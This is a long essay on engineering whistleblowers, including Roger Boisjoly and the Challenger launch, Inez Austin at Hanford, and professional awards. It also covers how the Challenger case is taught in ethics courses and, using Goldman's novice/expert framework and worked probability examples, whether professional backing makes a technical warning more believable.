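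His colleague Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, went further. He kept arguing with NASA while the others were off the line, and he refused to sign the written recommendation to launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch*. His superior in Utah signed it instead. McDonald's refusal, like an engineer's refusal to seal the plans for a car park, could be bypassed by finding someone more accommodating to sign.

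### Testimony and isolation

Boisjoly testified to the Commission on 14 and 25 February 1986, according to its hearing records. The night before he first testified in closed session, he wrote in his notebook that he hoped it would not ruin his career, his way of life or his family.

Boisjoly still expected to help redesign the joint, and Thiokol did put him on the work, but he later learned that managers had given instructions to keep him away from NASA. They held meetings without telling him and sometimes changed his contributions without his knowledge. He and four colleagues called themselves the "five lepers" because people avoided them in the corridors. According to McDonough, the only gesture of support he received after his testimony was a hug from the astronaut Sally Ride.

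Some powerful outsiders now supported him, though none of them represented his profession. The Commission could make Thiokol's managers answer questions in public. On 14 May 1986, members of the House of Representatives discussed the company's treatment of the whistleblowers, according to the index entry in the Congressional Record's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986). A resolution introduced the same day would have barred Thiokol from NASA contracts until the government investigated the matter.

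That pressure appears to have helped McDonald. Thiokol had effectively demoted him after his testimony, but then put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. He did get less prominent work in the 1990s, but the Los Angeles Times overstates this when it says his career was destroyed. Congress could threaten Thiokol's main source of income, which was much stronger protection than IEEE had given the BART engineers.

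The resolution did less for Boisjoly. On 16 May, two days later, he and others met Thiokol's top executives to tell them that morale had collapsed. He recalled that the chief executive called him "son" and said he would not get far at Thiokol "with that kind of attitude". About a month later, he said, it was all over. He took medical leave for post-traumatic stress disorder and then resigned. He filed two lawsuits against Thiokol, and courts dismissed both.

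When Boisjoly sued, Thiokol did everything it could to discredit him, by his own account. He replied that the company had almost doubled his salary between 1980 and 1986, which it was unlikely to have done for a bad engineer. This was a good reply, and he could make it without a licence or the support of an engineering society.

### A second career

In January 1987 Boisjoly spoke at MIT about the events before the launch. That autumn the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) included his account in the papers of its annual meeting, according to the case study *Roger Boisjoly*. This is the earliest clear sign of support from an engineering society. The platform had some value, but ASME provided it more than a year after he had needed someone to write to Thiokol or pay for a lawyer.

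Boisjoly set up a business in forensic engineering, the investigation of failures, often for use in court. He also gave more than 300 lectures on ethics and organisations. Around October 1988, nearly three decades after finishing his degree, he took both licensing exams on consecutive days and passed. A licence is more useful to a forensic engineer than to a rocket designer, because some states treat expert testimony about engineering as engineering practice.

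Boisjoly got the licence, the platform and the honours after he had lost his job. Public teaching of his case also started at about this time, and he was one of the teachers. At MIT he urged students to get a licence even if their field didn't require one, and to join a society and push it to support its members. He thought the technical societies put the interests of industry, which gave them resources, ahead of their members' interests.

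### The AAAS prize

AAAS is a general scientific society, and its board created the Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility in 1980. According to AAAS's *About the Award*, the actions that qualify include protecting the public's health, safety or welfare, and a winner need not be a distinguished scientist. Under the rules for 2026, anyone can submit a nomination, including the nominees themselves. A multidisciplinary committee reviews the nominations and makes a recommendation, and the board of directors makes the final decision. The committee considers whether the nominee upheld scientific freedom or responsibility, whether the issue was important, whether the act took courage and, where relevant, the nominee's intellectual contributions. The prize is now $5,000.

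AAAS honoured Boisjoly in 1988 for his "exemplary and repeated efforts to fulfill his professional responsibilities as an engineer". In its citation, AAAS credited him with alerting others to life-threatening design problems and steadfastly recommending against the launch.

The University of Massachusetts Lowell, where Boisjoly had studied, also gave him a Distinguished Alumni Award in 1987. The National Space Society, which promotes space exploration, gave him an award for professional integrity and personal courage. NASA sent him a certificate of appreciation for his help with the investigation, but not for trying to prevent the accident. In 2003 he told the Los Angeles Times that NASA had tried to blackball him from the industry.

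### Did the prize make him legitimate?

People often say that an award gives a dissenter legitimacy, because it is a public statement by respectable people that the dissenter acted rightly. When Boisjoly spoke at MIT in about 1989, the host told the audience about his AAAS prize and remarked that Boisjoly had not mentioned it himself. The host evidently thought the prize would help the audience see why they should listen to Boisjoly.

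Most people who had heard of Boisjoly in 1988 already thought he had been right. The explosion had shown that the danger was real. The Commission had established that he and his colleagues argued against the launch, and it had called the decision flawed. Pennisi, in *Challenger's Whistle-Blower*, a profile published four years after the disaster, writes that he became "both a national hero and a professional pariah" within eight months of it. That was by about the autumn of 1986, well before AAAS chose him.

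The profile also describes him as still ostracised about two years after the prize, when he was starting his new careers. The AAAS prize had not stopped people in his industry from shunning him. Former colleagues who thought he had endangered their jobs had no particular reason to change their minds just because a scientific society disagreed.

The Commission had to explain an accident, so it mostly asked who knew what and why the warning had not reached the top. The AAAS prize added a judgement about Boisjoly's duty, which was that objecting had been part of his job as an engineer. That judgement would have been just as correct if the O-rings had held.

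AAAS probably would not have made that judgement if they had. In the Online Ethics Center's *The Explosion of the Challenger*, Boisjoly recalls telling Thompson and their boss on the morning of the launch that he hoped for a safe flight, but also hoped the seals would come back burned almost all the way through. Then perhaps someone with authority would stop the flights until Thiokol had fixed the joints. If that had happened, seven people would have lived and he would have deserved just as much credit for speaking up, but probably very few people outside Thiokol and NASA would ever have heard of him.

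### Inez Austin and Marc Edwards

AAAS has honoured at least one engineer even though no disaster had confirmed her warning. Inez Austin worked for Westinghouse Hanford, the main contractor at the Hanford Site in Washington state, where the government used to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Inez Austin*, her managers asked her in June 1990 to certify that it was safe to pump radioactive waste out of five old underground tanks. Two of the tanks contained ferrocyanide, which can explode under some conditions.

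Austin thought the chance of an accident was perhaps one in ten, and she wanted to wait for studies that were due soon. Her boss cut her warnings from the document and sent it back for her signature. She refused to sign, which halted the pumping. Westinghouse gave her the lowest ratings of her eleven years there, moved her into a dirty trailer and asked her to see a psychiatrist.

AAAS gave her the prize in 1992 for trying to prevent hazards from nuclear waste, and praised her for reflecting "the paramount professional duty of engineers" to protect the public. Nothing had exploded, and the research she wanted to wait for took about three years, so AAAS probably made its decision before anyone knew how dangerous the pumping would have been. Leaving the waste in the tanks was also risky. The US Senate had concluded in 1989 that the tanks had to be pumped dry to prevent an explosion. AAAS didn't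 have to decide which risk was greater to reasonably honour her for refusing to certify something she thought unsafe.

Her case is therefore a better test than Boisjoly's of what a prize can do by itself. The prize gave her some legitimacy, because a national scientific body said she had done her duty when her employer was treating her as a nuisance, but it did not protect her. She had moved to a new job under a settlement in December 1990, and her boss there said he had orders not to give her any work. She was still given none after the prize, and in October 1993 Westinghouse demoted her again. Six days later she held a press conference, and from then on she got assignments.

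The press conference apparently helped Austin's working life more than the prize had, though the prize may have helped her attract reporters. She left Hanford in 1996 after Westinghouse advertised her job while she was on holiday. In 2000 a jury decided that the company had not fired her and that she had failed to reapply. She appealed and eventually settled. It took her three years to find another job in the region. Much of this account comes from Austin herself, but the demotion, the verdict and the long search for work suggest that a prize does little to protect its winner.

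AAAS also said that she had inspired her co-workers. Perhaps she had inspired some of them, but others had harassed and threatened her.

Marc Edwards, an engineering professor, has received both awards. IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology gave him the Barus Award in 2013 for exposing extreme levels of lead in Washington, DC's drinking water, and AAAS honoured him in 2018. His case involved no explosion either, but the harm had already begun and other people could test the water themselves. Even more than Boisjoly, he could show that he was right without a prize. Austin was warning about an accident that might never happen, so a sceptic had nothing comparable to measure.

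### The Barus Award

The Barus Award is closer to an engineering profession's own judgment of a dissenter. According to IEEE SSIT's *Barus Award & Recipients*, it goes to people who have protected the public's health, safety or welfare within IEEE's field "despite risk to their career and professional reputation". The BART engineers received the first one in 1978. The society lists 12 awards up to 2018, or about one every three or four years.

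The award is named after Carl Barus, who chaired the awards committee from about 1985 to 1990. He collected articles, internal reports, memos and letters about each candidate, and interviewed people who knew the case when that seemed useful. Stephen Unger wrote that this research made the society confident that no damaging facts about a winner would suddenly emerge.

Because of this checking, a manager who hears that an engineer has won the award learns that informed people examined her conduct and thought well of it. AAAS has a selection process too, but IEEE's society has more experts in electrical systems. Neither body would normally rerun the tests behind a warning, so an award is better evidence that an engineer behaved well than that she was right.

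This kind of award matters most when official bodies have ruled against the recipient. David Monts had already lost his case against the University of New Orleans when he received the Barus Award in 2003. No disaster or presidential commission had vindicated him, so the award probably did more for his reputation than the AAAS prize did for Boisjoly's.

The Barus Award has gone to people in computing, including Max Blankenzee, a programmer at BART; Virginia Edgerton, the 1979 winner, who had warned about the computer system behind New York City's emergency calls; and Philip Koopman, who won in 2018 for uncovering defects in car software. None of the winners up to 2018 received it for a warning about AI, and no AI researcher appears to have won the AAAS prize up to 2026. Under AAAS's rules, a researcher who had warned about an AI system would be eligible without a licence or an engineering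 degree, and could nominate herself with letters of support from two people.

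## How did Challenger become a standard ethics lesson, and what has the teaching achieved?

Challenger suited teachers of engineering ethics because the launch decision was well documented and included a clear moment when someone could have chosen differently. The case has probably taught many students that engineers are right to object to a danger. There is much less evidence that it makes students more likely to object, or makes others more likely to believe them when they do.

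### How the case reached students

Boisjoly was one of the first people to teach the Challenger case. The Online Ethics Center later divided his 1987 account into seven episodes, each followed by several possible responses, so that students can decide what they would have done in his place. It files the case under "Engineers and Scientists Behaving Well". On the last page, it tells students that he "consistently took an ethical course of action" and mentions his AAAS prize, which helps to present him as an example.

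Other teachers focused on Robert Lund, the vice-president who withdrew his recommendation against the launch after Jerry Mason told him to put on his management hat. Luegenbiehl and Davis opened their teaching guide to the codes with Lund's dilemma, and *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a chapter in an open textbook hosted by Cleveland State University, reprints Davis's version of the story. According to Texas A&M University's guide for instructors (2017), the main lesson students should take from the case is that an engineer's responsibility to the public comes before any other.

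The accreditation rules gave every engineering department a reason to teach some ethics. In 2000, ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, began explicitly requiring graduates to have "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility", according to *A Systematic Review of the 2016 National Academy of Engineering Exemplary Ethics Programs* (Hess, Kerr and Lin, 2023). ABET's 2016 revision also required graduates to be able to recognise these responsibilities in practice and make informed judgements about them. Neither version mentions Challenger, and departments vary widely in how they teach ethics.

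Challenger is very likely among the most widely taught cases in American engineering, but there seems to be no count of the courses that use it, so the share of students who study it is unknown. Lynch and Kline (2000), in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, described it as already "part of engineering folklore". The Rochester Institute of Technology ran a whole class on it, with professors from four disciplines. In June 2013 the American Society of Civil Engineers invited Allan McDonald, Boisjoly's former colleague, to speak to students in California (Hoke, 2013). A continuing-education course for practising engineers tells the story of Boisjoly and the "five lepers" and prints NSPE's rule on overruled judgement alongside it.

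### Davis's argument about Lund

Michael Davis's 1991 article *Thinking Like an Engineer* is the most influential philosophical use of the case. The Online Ethics Center republished it in 2009 and calls it a "landmark essay". Davis asks whether Lund, knowing only what he knew that night, should have thought like a manager when Mason asked him to. The argument, as Luegenbiehl and Davis present it to students, is roughly as follows.

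1. Engineers share an ideal, which is to make useful things that are safe, and they can serve it better by cooperating.
2. A code of ethics sets the terms of that cooperation. It is a convention among engineers, and it applies to anyone who works as one.
3. Each engineer gains if the others put public safety first. Engineers are safer as members of the public, and they also find it easier to refuse dangerous work.
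4. Engineers generally do put safety first, so Lund had benefited from the convention.
5. Lund could justify an exception only by citing his own interests or Thiokol's. He could not accept that excuse from other engineers, because a code that allowed it would be useless.
6. So Lund should have decided as an engineer and stood by the recommendation not to launch.

The third step matters most. Without a shared rule, an engineer who refuses a dangerous job is only expressing a personal scruple. Her employer can treat that as a defect, much like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with someone less scrupulous. If engineers share the rule, she can say that engineers don't do this, and her employer has reason to expect the next engineer to say the same. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that Lund should have told Mason not to hire an engineer if he wanted a vice-president who thought like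 a manager.

This makes dissent part of the job instead of a matter of private conscience. The dissenter has more legitimacy because she no longer has to defend her own values against her employer's and only has to point out what kind of work she was hired to do.

### Do the premises hold?

Luegenbiehl and Davis's evidence for the fourth premise is that Lund's own engineers recommended against launching, but that is only one group on one night. Lynch and Kline cite better evidence from Hans Mark, NASA's deputy director until six months before the disaster. Mark took part in twelve shuttle launch decisions, and each time some engineers opposed the launch because they feared a catastrophic failure. Objecting was evidently normal, but the convention also requires engineers to hold out under pressure. Most of Thiokol's engineers fell silent once the managers began to change their minds.

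The third premise gives Lund no selfish reason to comply, because he would have done best by breaking the rule just once while every other engineer kept it. Only Davis's general point about fairness binds him, since Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that societies rarely punish anyone for breaking a code. They also imagine Mason replying that NASA would look for a more agreeable supplier if Thiokol refused. A code protects a company from being replaced in this way only if its competitors' engineers would refuse too.

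The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, which also raises the question of whether they belonged to "the public". They probably did by Luegenbiehl and Davis's own definition, because they seem to have known nothing of that evening's argument about the O-rings and so could not judge the risk for themselves.

The fifth premise is the most doubtful because it assumes that Lund set safety aside to please NASA or protect the contract. He may instead have persuaded himself that the seals would hold. In that case he was still thinking as an engineer, though badly, and a rule that safety comes first would not have corrected his mistake about the rubber. Davis's argument works well against the claim that the contract matters more than the risk, but less well against the claim that the risk is small.

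### How the damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in a 1996 book that managers and engineers at Thiokol and NASA had come to accept damaged O-rings through a series of small decisions, each of which looked reasonable at the time. She called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, which Lynch and Kline summarise at length, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

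Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their paper with Boisjoly, trace this process through the shuttle's flight history. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. They blamed the putty at that spot. No flight in the next three years had worse damage, so later damage fell within what the engineers called their experience base. A flight in April 1985 exceeded it, with erosion of 0.068 inches. The shuttle launched on 12 January 1986, just over two weeks before Challenger, came back with erosion at three joints, but this was again within the experience base. The engineers were now comparing damage with earlier damage, although the joint should not have leaked at all.

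Vaughan also gives a less sinister reading of Mason's remark about hats. Everyone on the call, including the managers, had trained as an engineer. When engineers disagreed, senior people with engineering experience normally made the decision. The managers also had technical reasons for theirs: a seal had leaked on a flight at 75°F, and they believed that the second O-ring would work if the first one failed.

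According to Vaughan, NASA routinely questioned contractors' recommendations and had not reversed the burden of proof, although Boisjoly and Lund thought it had. The questioning looked like a new standard to Thiokol's engineers because they were now recommending a delay.

This last part is less convincing. Questioning both recommendations equally hard isn't neutral when a mistaken delay wastes a few hours and a mistaken launch kills seven people. Robison and colleagues also point out that Thiokol's boosters were certified only down to 40°F, and the forecast for launch time was below 30°F. The people who wanted to launch were therefore the ones proposing something unusual.

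Still, in Vaughan's account, the engineers had seriously weakened their own credibility by helping to certify the joints as an acceptable risk, flight after flight. Managers could hold those judgements against them, and a licence or a code would not have removed that record. The engineers would have needed to question the damage much earlier, before anyone faced a dramatic choice.

### What is wrong with heroes

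Lynch and Kline conclude that ethics courses prepare students for the wrong situation. A student who learns to resist a wicked manager may not notice a hazard that decent colleagues have gradually stopped worrying about. Many classroom cases also offer only two choices, risking one's job or going along with something dangerous, which can make ethics seem to require self-sacrifice. Lynch and Kline call Boisjoly's conduct heroic but doubt that many students want a life like his.

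In *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, Burgess writes that some of her students wonder whether Boisjoly was heroic enough and ask why he didn't contact the astronauts or the press. She replies that engineers at such meetings normally argued their case and then accepted the decision, and that he didn't know the shuttle would explode. NSPE's *Whistleblowing: What Have We Learned Since the Challenger?* notes that people branded him a whistleblower for what he told the Presidential Commission afterwards. The night before the launch is therefore an odd choice for a lesson in whistleblowing, since no whistleblowing took place that night.

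Lynch and Kline would still teach the disasters but ask different questions about them. One of their examples is the DC-10, an airliner whose cargo door could blow out and damage the controls. After this happened on a flight in 1972, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, called for a redesign, but his managers refused. In 1974, a DC-10 lost its cargo door and crashed near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

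Teachers usually ask students whether Applegate should have gone public. Lynch and Kline would also have students study Convair's contract, which made the company responsible for design changes after the initial agreement. This gave its managers a reason to reject the memo. Engineers often help to negotiate such contracts and could look for this problem before the aeroplane is built.

This seems sensible to teach, but Lynch and Kline propose the method without testing whether students who learn it notice hazards sooner. The method is also of limited use to an engineer who has already noticed a hazard and been overruled. They acknowledge that whistleblowing may then be the only option left.

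Lynch and Kline use Hans Mark's recollection to argue that NASA could not have let every worried engineer stop a launch. It also raises the harder question of whether a manager should have believed any particular warning. No shuttle had been lost before Challenger, so the feared catastrophe had not happened in any launch that Mark saw go ahead over an objection. The objections could still have been sound, since a launch with a one in fifty chance of disaster will usually go well. But this record helps to explain why one more warning might not have sounded exceptional.

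Students who learn about only one warning, which proved correct, will get a misleading idea of how often such warnings come true. They would learn more about credibility if their teachers also covered warnings that turned out to be wrong, and others that were reasonable even though nothing went wrong.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that they had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. Their 13 charts left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 earlier flights, including all those without damage. Tufte plotted an index of O-ring damage against temperature for every flight, and the damage was worst on the coldest one. If the engineers had shown NASA such a chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".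 Others repeated the claim, including a columnist at AskTog, a site about software design, who wrote that Tufte's slide "would have saved the astronauts".

Robison and colleagues make three main replies.

- The engineers did not have the data. They knew the calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other information, and had received nothing.
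- Tufte measured the wrong thing. His index combined several kinds of damage, mainly erosion, but the engineers' main fear was that a cold O-ring would not seal at all and would let hot gas blow past it.
- He mixed two kinds of temperature on one axis. On the cold flight of January 1985 the air was at 64°F at launch, but the O-rings were at about 53°F because they had been sitting in the cold for days.

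The first reply is the most important. It refutes the charge of incompetence, because nobody can fairly blame engineers for leaving out data they had asked for and not been given. The second reply matters less than Robison and colleagues suggest, because Tufte's index also ranks the two flights as the engineers did, scoring the cold flight 11 and the 75°F flight 4.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in the paper, but it acknowledges that the evidence was weak and that two flights were not much of a basis for a general rule. The test results were also mixed. When Arnold Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved them slightly apart, the ring stayed in contact with both plates at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Yet Thiokol had fired four full-sized motors on the ground with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F, and those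 seals had held.

The engineers' best argument for waiting for a warmer day was that Challenger would fly in far colder conditions than any earlier shuttle, with a joint that had already leaked for reasons they didn't fully understand. That uncertainty was a good reason to delay, even though they did not know that cold would make the seals fail.

Robison and colleagues concede that the presentation could have been better. A single slide with Thompson's three results would have been clearer than most of the charts, and the engineers had those numbers. But Tufte was much too confident that a chart would have stopped the launch. NASA's managers had already heard the contractor's vice-president of engineering recommend against launching, and they could have cited the ground firings to counter Thompson's results.

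Tufte and Robison and colleagues disagree about why the warning failed to persuade. If Tufte is right, the engineers lost credibility by communicating poorly and needed lessons in statistics. If Robison and colleagues are right, the engineers needed better data and managers who would treat uncertainty as a reason to delay. Neither explanation gives much weight to the engineers' lack of licences or support from a professional society.

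### What happens to students

The best-known evidence on students is discouraging. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech asked whether students' concern for public welfare grows or shrinks during an engineering degree. She followed 326 students from their first year to graduation, and some of them into work, according to Glessmer (2025). NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014) reports that they came from a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college, all in the United States.

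Cech measured how much importance students gave to their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern fell significantly during the degree. It did not recover among those who took engineering jobs, according to UNC Charlotte's summary of the study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*.

Cech attributes the decline partly to a culture that treats social questions as separate from real engineering and less important. Students saw ethical and social issues as less central to their programmes than technical subjects. But what students cared about was related to their programme's emphasis, which Cech calls a "silver lining" in her slides because departments can change that emphasis.

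The study counts against assuming that students leave with more concern for the public just because ABET requires their department to teach ethics, but it does not show that lessons about Challenger fail. Students may become less idealistic as they get older whatever they study, and those who care most about public welfare may choose departments that emphasise it. The survey also measured what students said was important to them, and a graduate who rates social consciousness lower might still refuse to sign a false test report.

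Studies of particular courses are little help in choosing a better method. In 2018 Justin Hess and Grant Fore reviewed 26 articles about ethics teaching for American engineers. According to a summary by Hess and colleagues, codes of ethics and case studies were the most common methods. About 42% of the articles described courses that used philosophical ethics, and only 8% described work with communities. Most courses aimed to help students notice ethical problems or reason about them. Relatively few explicitly tried to build the courage or commitment an engineer needs when a manager tells her to change her mind.

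The 2023 review found a similar emphasis in 24 programmes that the National Academy of Engineering had named as exemplary. All of them aimed to make students more aware of ethical issues. Teachers mostly assessed students through assignments and written reflections. From these, a teacher can tell whether a student understands Boisjoly's position, but not whether the student would have spoken up in his place.

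Better measurement is possible but unpopular. In one project, testing students before and after a course would have taken up to four hours, and the engineering faculty refused to give up that much teaching time. Even a good test of reasoning would not show how students act years later, under financial and deadline pressure.

Newer research has broadened the teaching methods more than it has settled these questions. In *Film as Ethical Experience in Engineering Education* (2026), researchers in Sweden describe a module that combined a lecture, a film and a seminar, and analyse 76 written reflections from its 80 students. Students had to write the reflections to complete the course, so they are better evidence of how students engaged with the film than of any lasting change. The 2025 review *Emotions in Engineering Ethics Education*, by a team working in six countries, examined how researchers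 treat emotion in this teaching. The team was surprised by how little of the literature took a social or critical perspective. That gap matters for dissenters because Boisjoly's fear and isolation came largely from how his colleagues and managers treated him.

### What happens to everyone else

None of these studies measured what the public thinks of dissenting engineers. Ethics courses reach future engineers, some of whom become managers. The most useful effect of teaching Challenger might be on a future manager in Lund's position, who would recognise the situation and listen to the engineers for longer. This is plausible, but testing it would require following graduates well into their careers.

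Most other people learn about Boisjoly from journalism. Air Mail's *Posing a Challenger*, for example, describes him "battling his superiors" for months and realising late at night that something terrible was about to happen. Stories like this probably make dissenters seem more admirable, but they do less to make the next dissenter credible. Readers already know that the shuttle exploded, while people hearing a warning before a launch can't know whether it will prove right.

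Teaching also did little to create the public's admiration for Boisjoly, which came before his first talk at MIT and more than a decade before ABET's ethics requirement took effect.

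## Does professional backing make a warning more believable?

Most people who have to act on a technical warning can't check it, so they have to judge the person giving it. A state senator can't work out how often a train control system will fail, and a manager with an engineering degree may not have time to repeat the tests. In theory, professional backing should help most when the backer has examined the danger and could have disagreed with the dissenter. Nobody appears to have tested this with licences or professional societies, so the case for it rests on a philosophical argument and on experiments about other kinds of speaker.

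### What listeners go by

A listener can ask whether the speaker knows the subject, whether she is honest, whether she has a stake in the answer, and what she gives up by speaking.

A licence is mainly evidence that an engineer knows her subject. It also gives her a reason to be honest, because a board can discipline her for leaving relevant facts out of a report. The rhetoric scholar Jean Goodwin, whom Mizrahi quotes in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, compares part of an appeal to expert authority with posting a bond. Experts give people some reason to trust them by staking their reputations on what they say, and a licensed engineer stakes her licence as well.

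A licence does little to show that an engineer who gives a warning is independent, since someone who wants her manager's job can also hold one. Professional support may also reduce what she loses by speaking out, which is good for her but could make her warning less convincing to a stranger.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Goldman, a philosopher, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

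- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their degrees and accreditation
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Novices struggle to judge experts by their arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice can't tell whether they are true. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Ordinary listeners seem to reason like this. In an experiment by Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, better arguments changed people's attitudes partly by making the speaker seem more expert. This effect tended to be stronger among people who thought they knew little about the subject.

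Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can also give a quick and polished answer. The opposite mistake, taking an uncertain answer as a lack of expertise, is at least as dangerous for a dissenter. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the O-rings, he said he couldn't. His answer accurately reflected how little data anyone had, but it might have made him look less expert than his opponents.

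On Goldman's account, credentials count because the people who award them agree that a candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts of the field. A licence is therefore evidence of agreement that an engineer is generally competent, not that the engineer is right about a particular danger, and it is little use to a novice when both sides have one.

Information about interests is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies chose to study their more promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify some suspicion of a manufacturer's assurances. A whole field can be biased too. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence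 to outsiders, and a society of those researchers would probably repeat the exaggeration instead of correcting it.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

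Safety engineers can rarely build a record like this. If a company listens to a warning and fixes the product, the accident doesn't happen and outsiders never learn whether it would have. If the company ignores the warning and gets lucky, the engineer looks wrong even if she described the risk accurately. Boisjoly's dispute over the beam at Garrett was unusual because a balsa-wood model settled it overnight.

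*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that a novice can reliably reach a better-justified opinion by assessing experts in this way. The doubt is reasonable when both sides have good credentials and something to gain. But someone who receives a safety warning doesn't always have to decide who is right. An inspector who can order a test, for example, only has to decide whether the warning is plausible enough to justify the test.

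### When agreement counts as evidence

Goldman shows that support from other experts is not always a reason to believe a dissenter more. Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says. Once a novice knows what the guru thinks, the followers' agreement gives her no further evidence, since they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong.

The rule holds for less devoted supporters as well. Take a claim that one expert already believes. A second expert's agreement makes the claim more likely only if

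P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false).

If the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when she is wrong as when she is right, Goldman calls him a "non-discriminating reflector" of her, and his agreement adds no evidence. This is true whether both probabilities are 100% or 40%. His agreement can add evidence even if he starts from her reasons, as long as he looks for flaws she may have missed and would be less likely to agree if he found some.

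The lift brake can illustrate this, with invented numbers. A safety inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new brake has a serious fault. An engineer at the company then warns him that it does. He thinks an engineer in her position would have a 60% chance of giving a warning if the fault were real and a 20% chance if it were not.

Out of 1,000 brakes like this one, 100 would be faulty and 900 sound. Engineers would give warnings for 60 of the faulty ones and 180 of the sound ones. So after hearing a warning, the inspector should put the chance of a fault at 60 out of 240, or 25%.

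Next, an engineering society sets up an independent panel that runs its own tests. The probability that the panel agrees with the engineer is 0.8 if the fault is real and 0.2 if it is not.

| What the inspector knows | Faulty brakes | Sound brakes | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the design is new | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The engineer has warned him | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| She has warned him and the panel agrees | 48 | 36 | 57% |
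| She has warned him and the panel disagrees | 12 | 144 | 8% |
| She has warned him and a society that supports every member supports her | 60 | 180 | 25% |

The panel's agreement more than doubles the chance of a fault, but its disagreement would have lowered that chance to 8%, below the 10% it was before the engineer spoke. A society can't strengthen a warning by agreeing with it unless it could also have weakened the warning by disagreeing. If it promises to support every member who gives a warning, it may pay for her lawyer and keep up her spirits, but its support gives the inspector no evidence about the brake.

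An award given after a lift has fallen doesn't change the estimate either, because by then everyone knows the brake was faulty. The same was true of Boisjoly's prize in 1988. People might have taken his next warning more seriously because he had been right about the O-rings, but they could have learned that from the Presidential Commission.

By this standard, the California society's local chapter did more for the BART engineers' credibility than IEEE did, because the chapter checked their complaints. IEEE's brief might have made a judge more willing to protect the three engineers, but it would not have given the judge any new reason to think the train control was unsafe.

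### Does a duty to warn make warnings weaker?

A code of ethics may affect how often engineers give warnings. Suppose a written duty made them less hesitant, so that they warned with probability 0.9 if a fault were real and 0.45 if it were not. They would report 90 of the 100 faulty brakes instead of 60, but also 405 of the 900 sound ones, so a single warning would raise the inspector's estimate of the chance of a fault only to 18%.

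This is a drawback of asking engineers to report dangers they aren't sure about, as NSPE's Board of Ethical Review does, but it may well be worth accepting. If the panel then tested each of those brakes, its agreement would raise the estimate to 47%, and the engineers and the panel together would catch 72 of the 100 faulty brakes instead of 48. The panel would have more than twice as many brakes to test, though, so a duty to warn works best if somebody has the time and money to look into the warnings.

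A licence might have the opposite effect. If fear of the board made engineers more careful, and halved the number of false alarms without changing the number of true ones, a warning would raise the estimate to 40% instead of 25%. But the actual rates are unknown, and licensed engineers may be no more careful than unlicensed colleagues, or may keep quiet about real faults because they fear the board.

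How much professional backing matters depends on what the inspector has to decide. A 25% chance that a lift will fall is easily enough to delay sales for a week of testing, so the engineer would hardly need anyone's backing. If the inspector had to decide whether to shut down lifts in three hundred hospitals, he might reasonably want the panel's opinion first.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

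In the classic experiment on credibility, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale short magazine and newspaper articles on four topics, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. The students read the same articles, but the source named at the end varied between students. Some saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy five days earlier. Others saw it attributed to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

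When students thought an article came from a trusted source, their opinions moved towards its position in a net 23.0% of cases (those that moved towards it minus those that moved away), compared with 6.6% for distrusted sources. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 81.5% of the factual questions correctly.

This resembles the position of a dissenter whose managers can repeat her argument accurately and still don't accept it. But the experiment doesn't show how much a licence would help her. The sources differed in honesty as well as competence, and students probably distrusted Pravda because they thought it would lie. The main results also came from only 61 students and varied by topic. The gap in persuasion between the sources was 36 percentage points for submarines, but on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive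 than Fortune magazine.

The advantage of a trusted source didn't last, either. When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later, their scepticism about the distrusted sources had faded, apparently because they no longer connected the articles with the people who had supposedly written them. If warnings work the same way, a dissenter's standing matters most when people have to decide at once, as they did the night before the Challenger launch.

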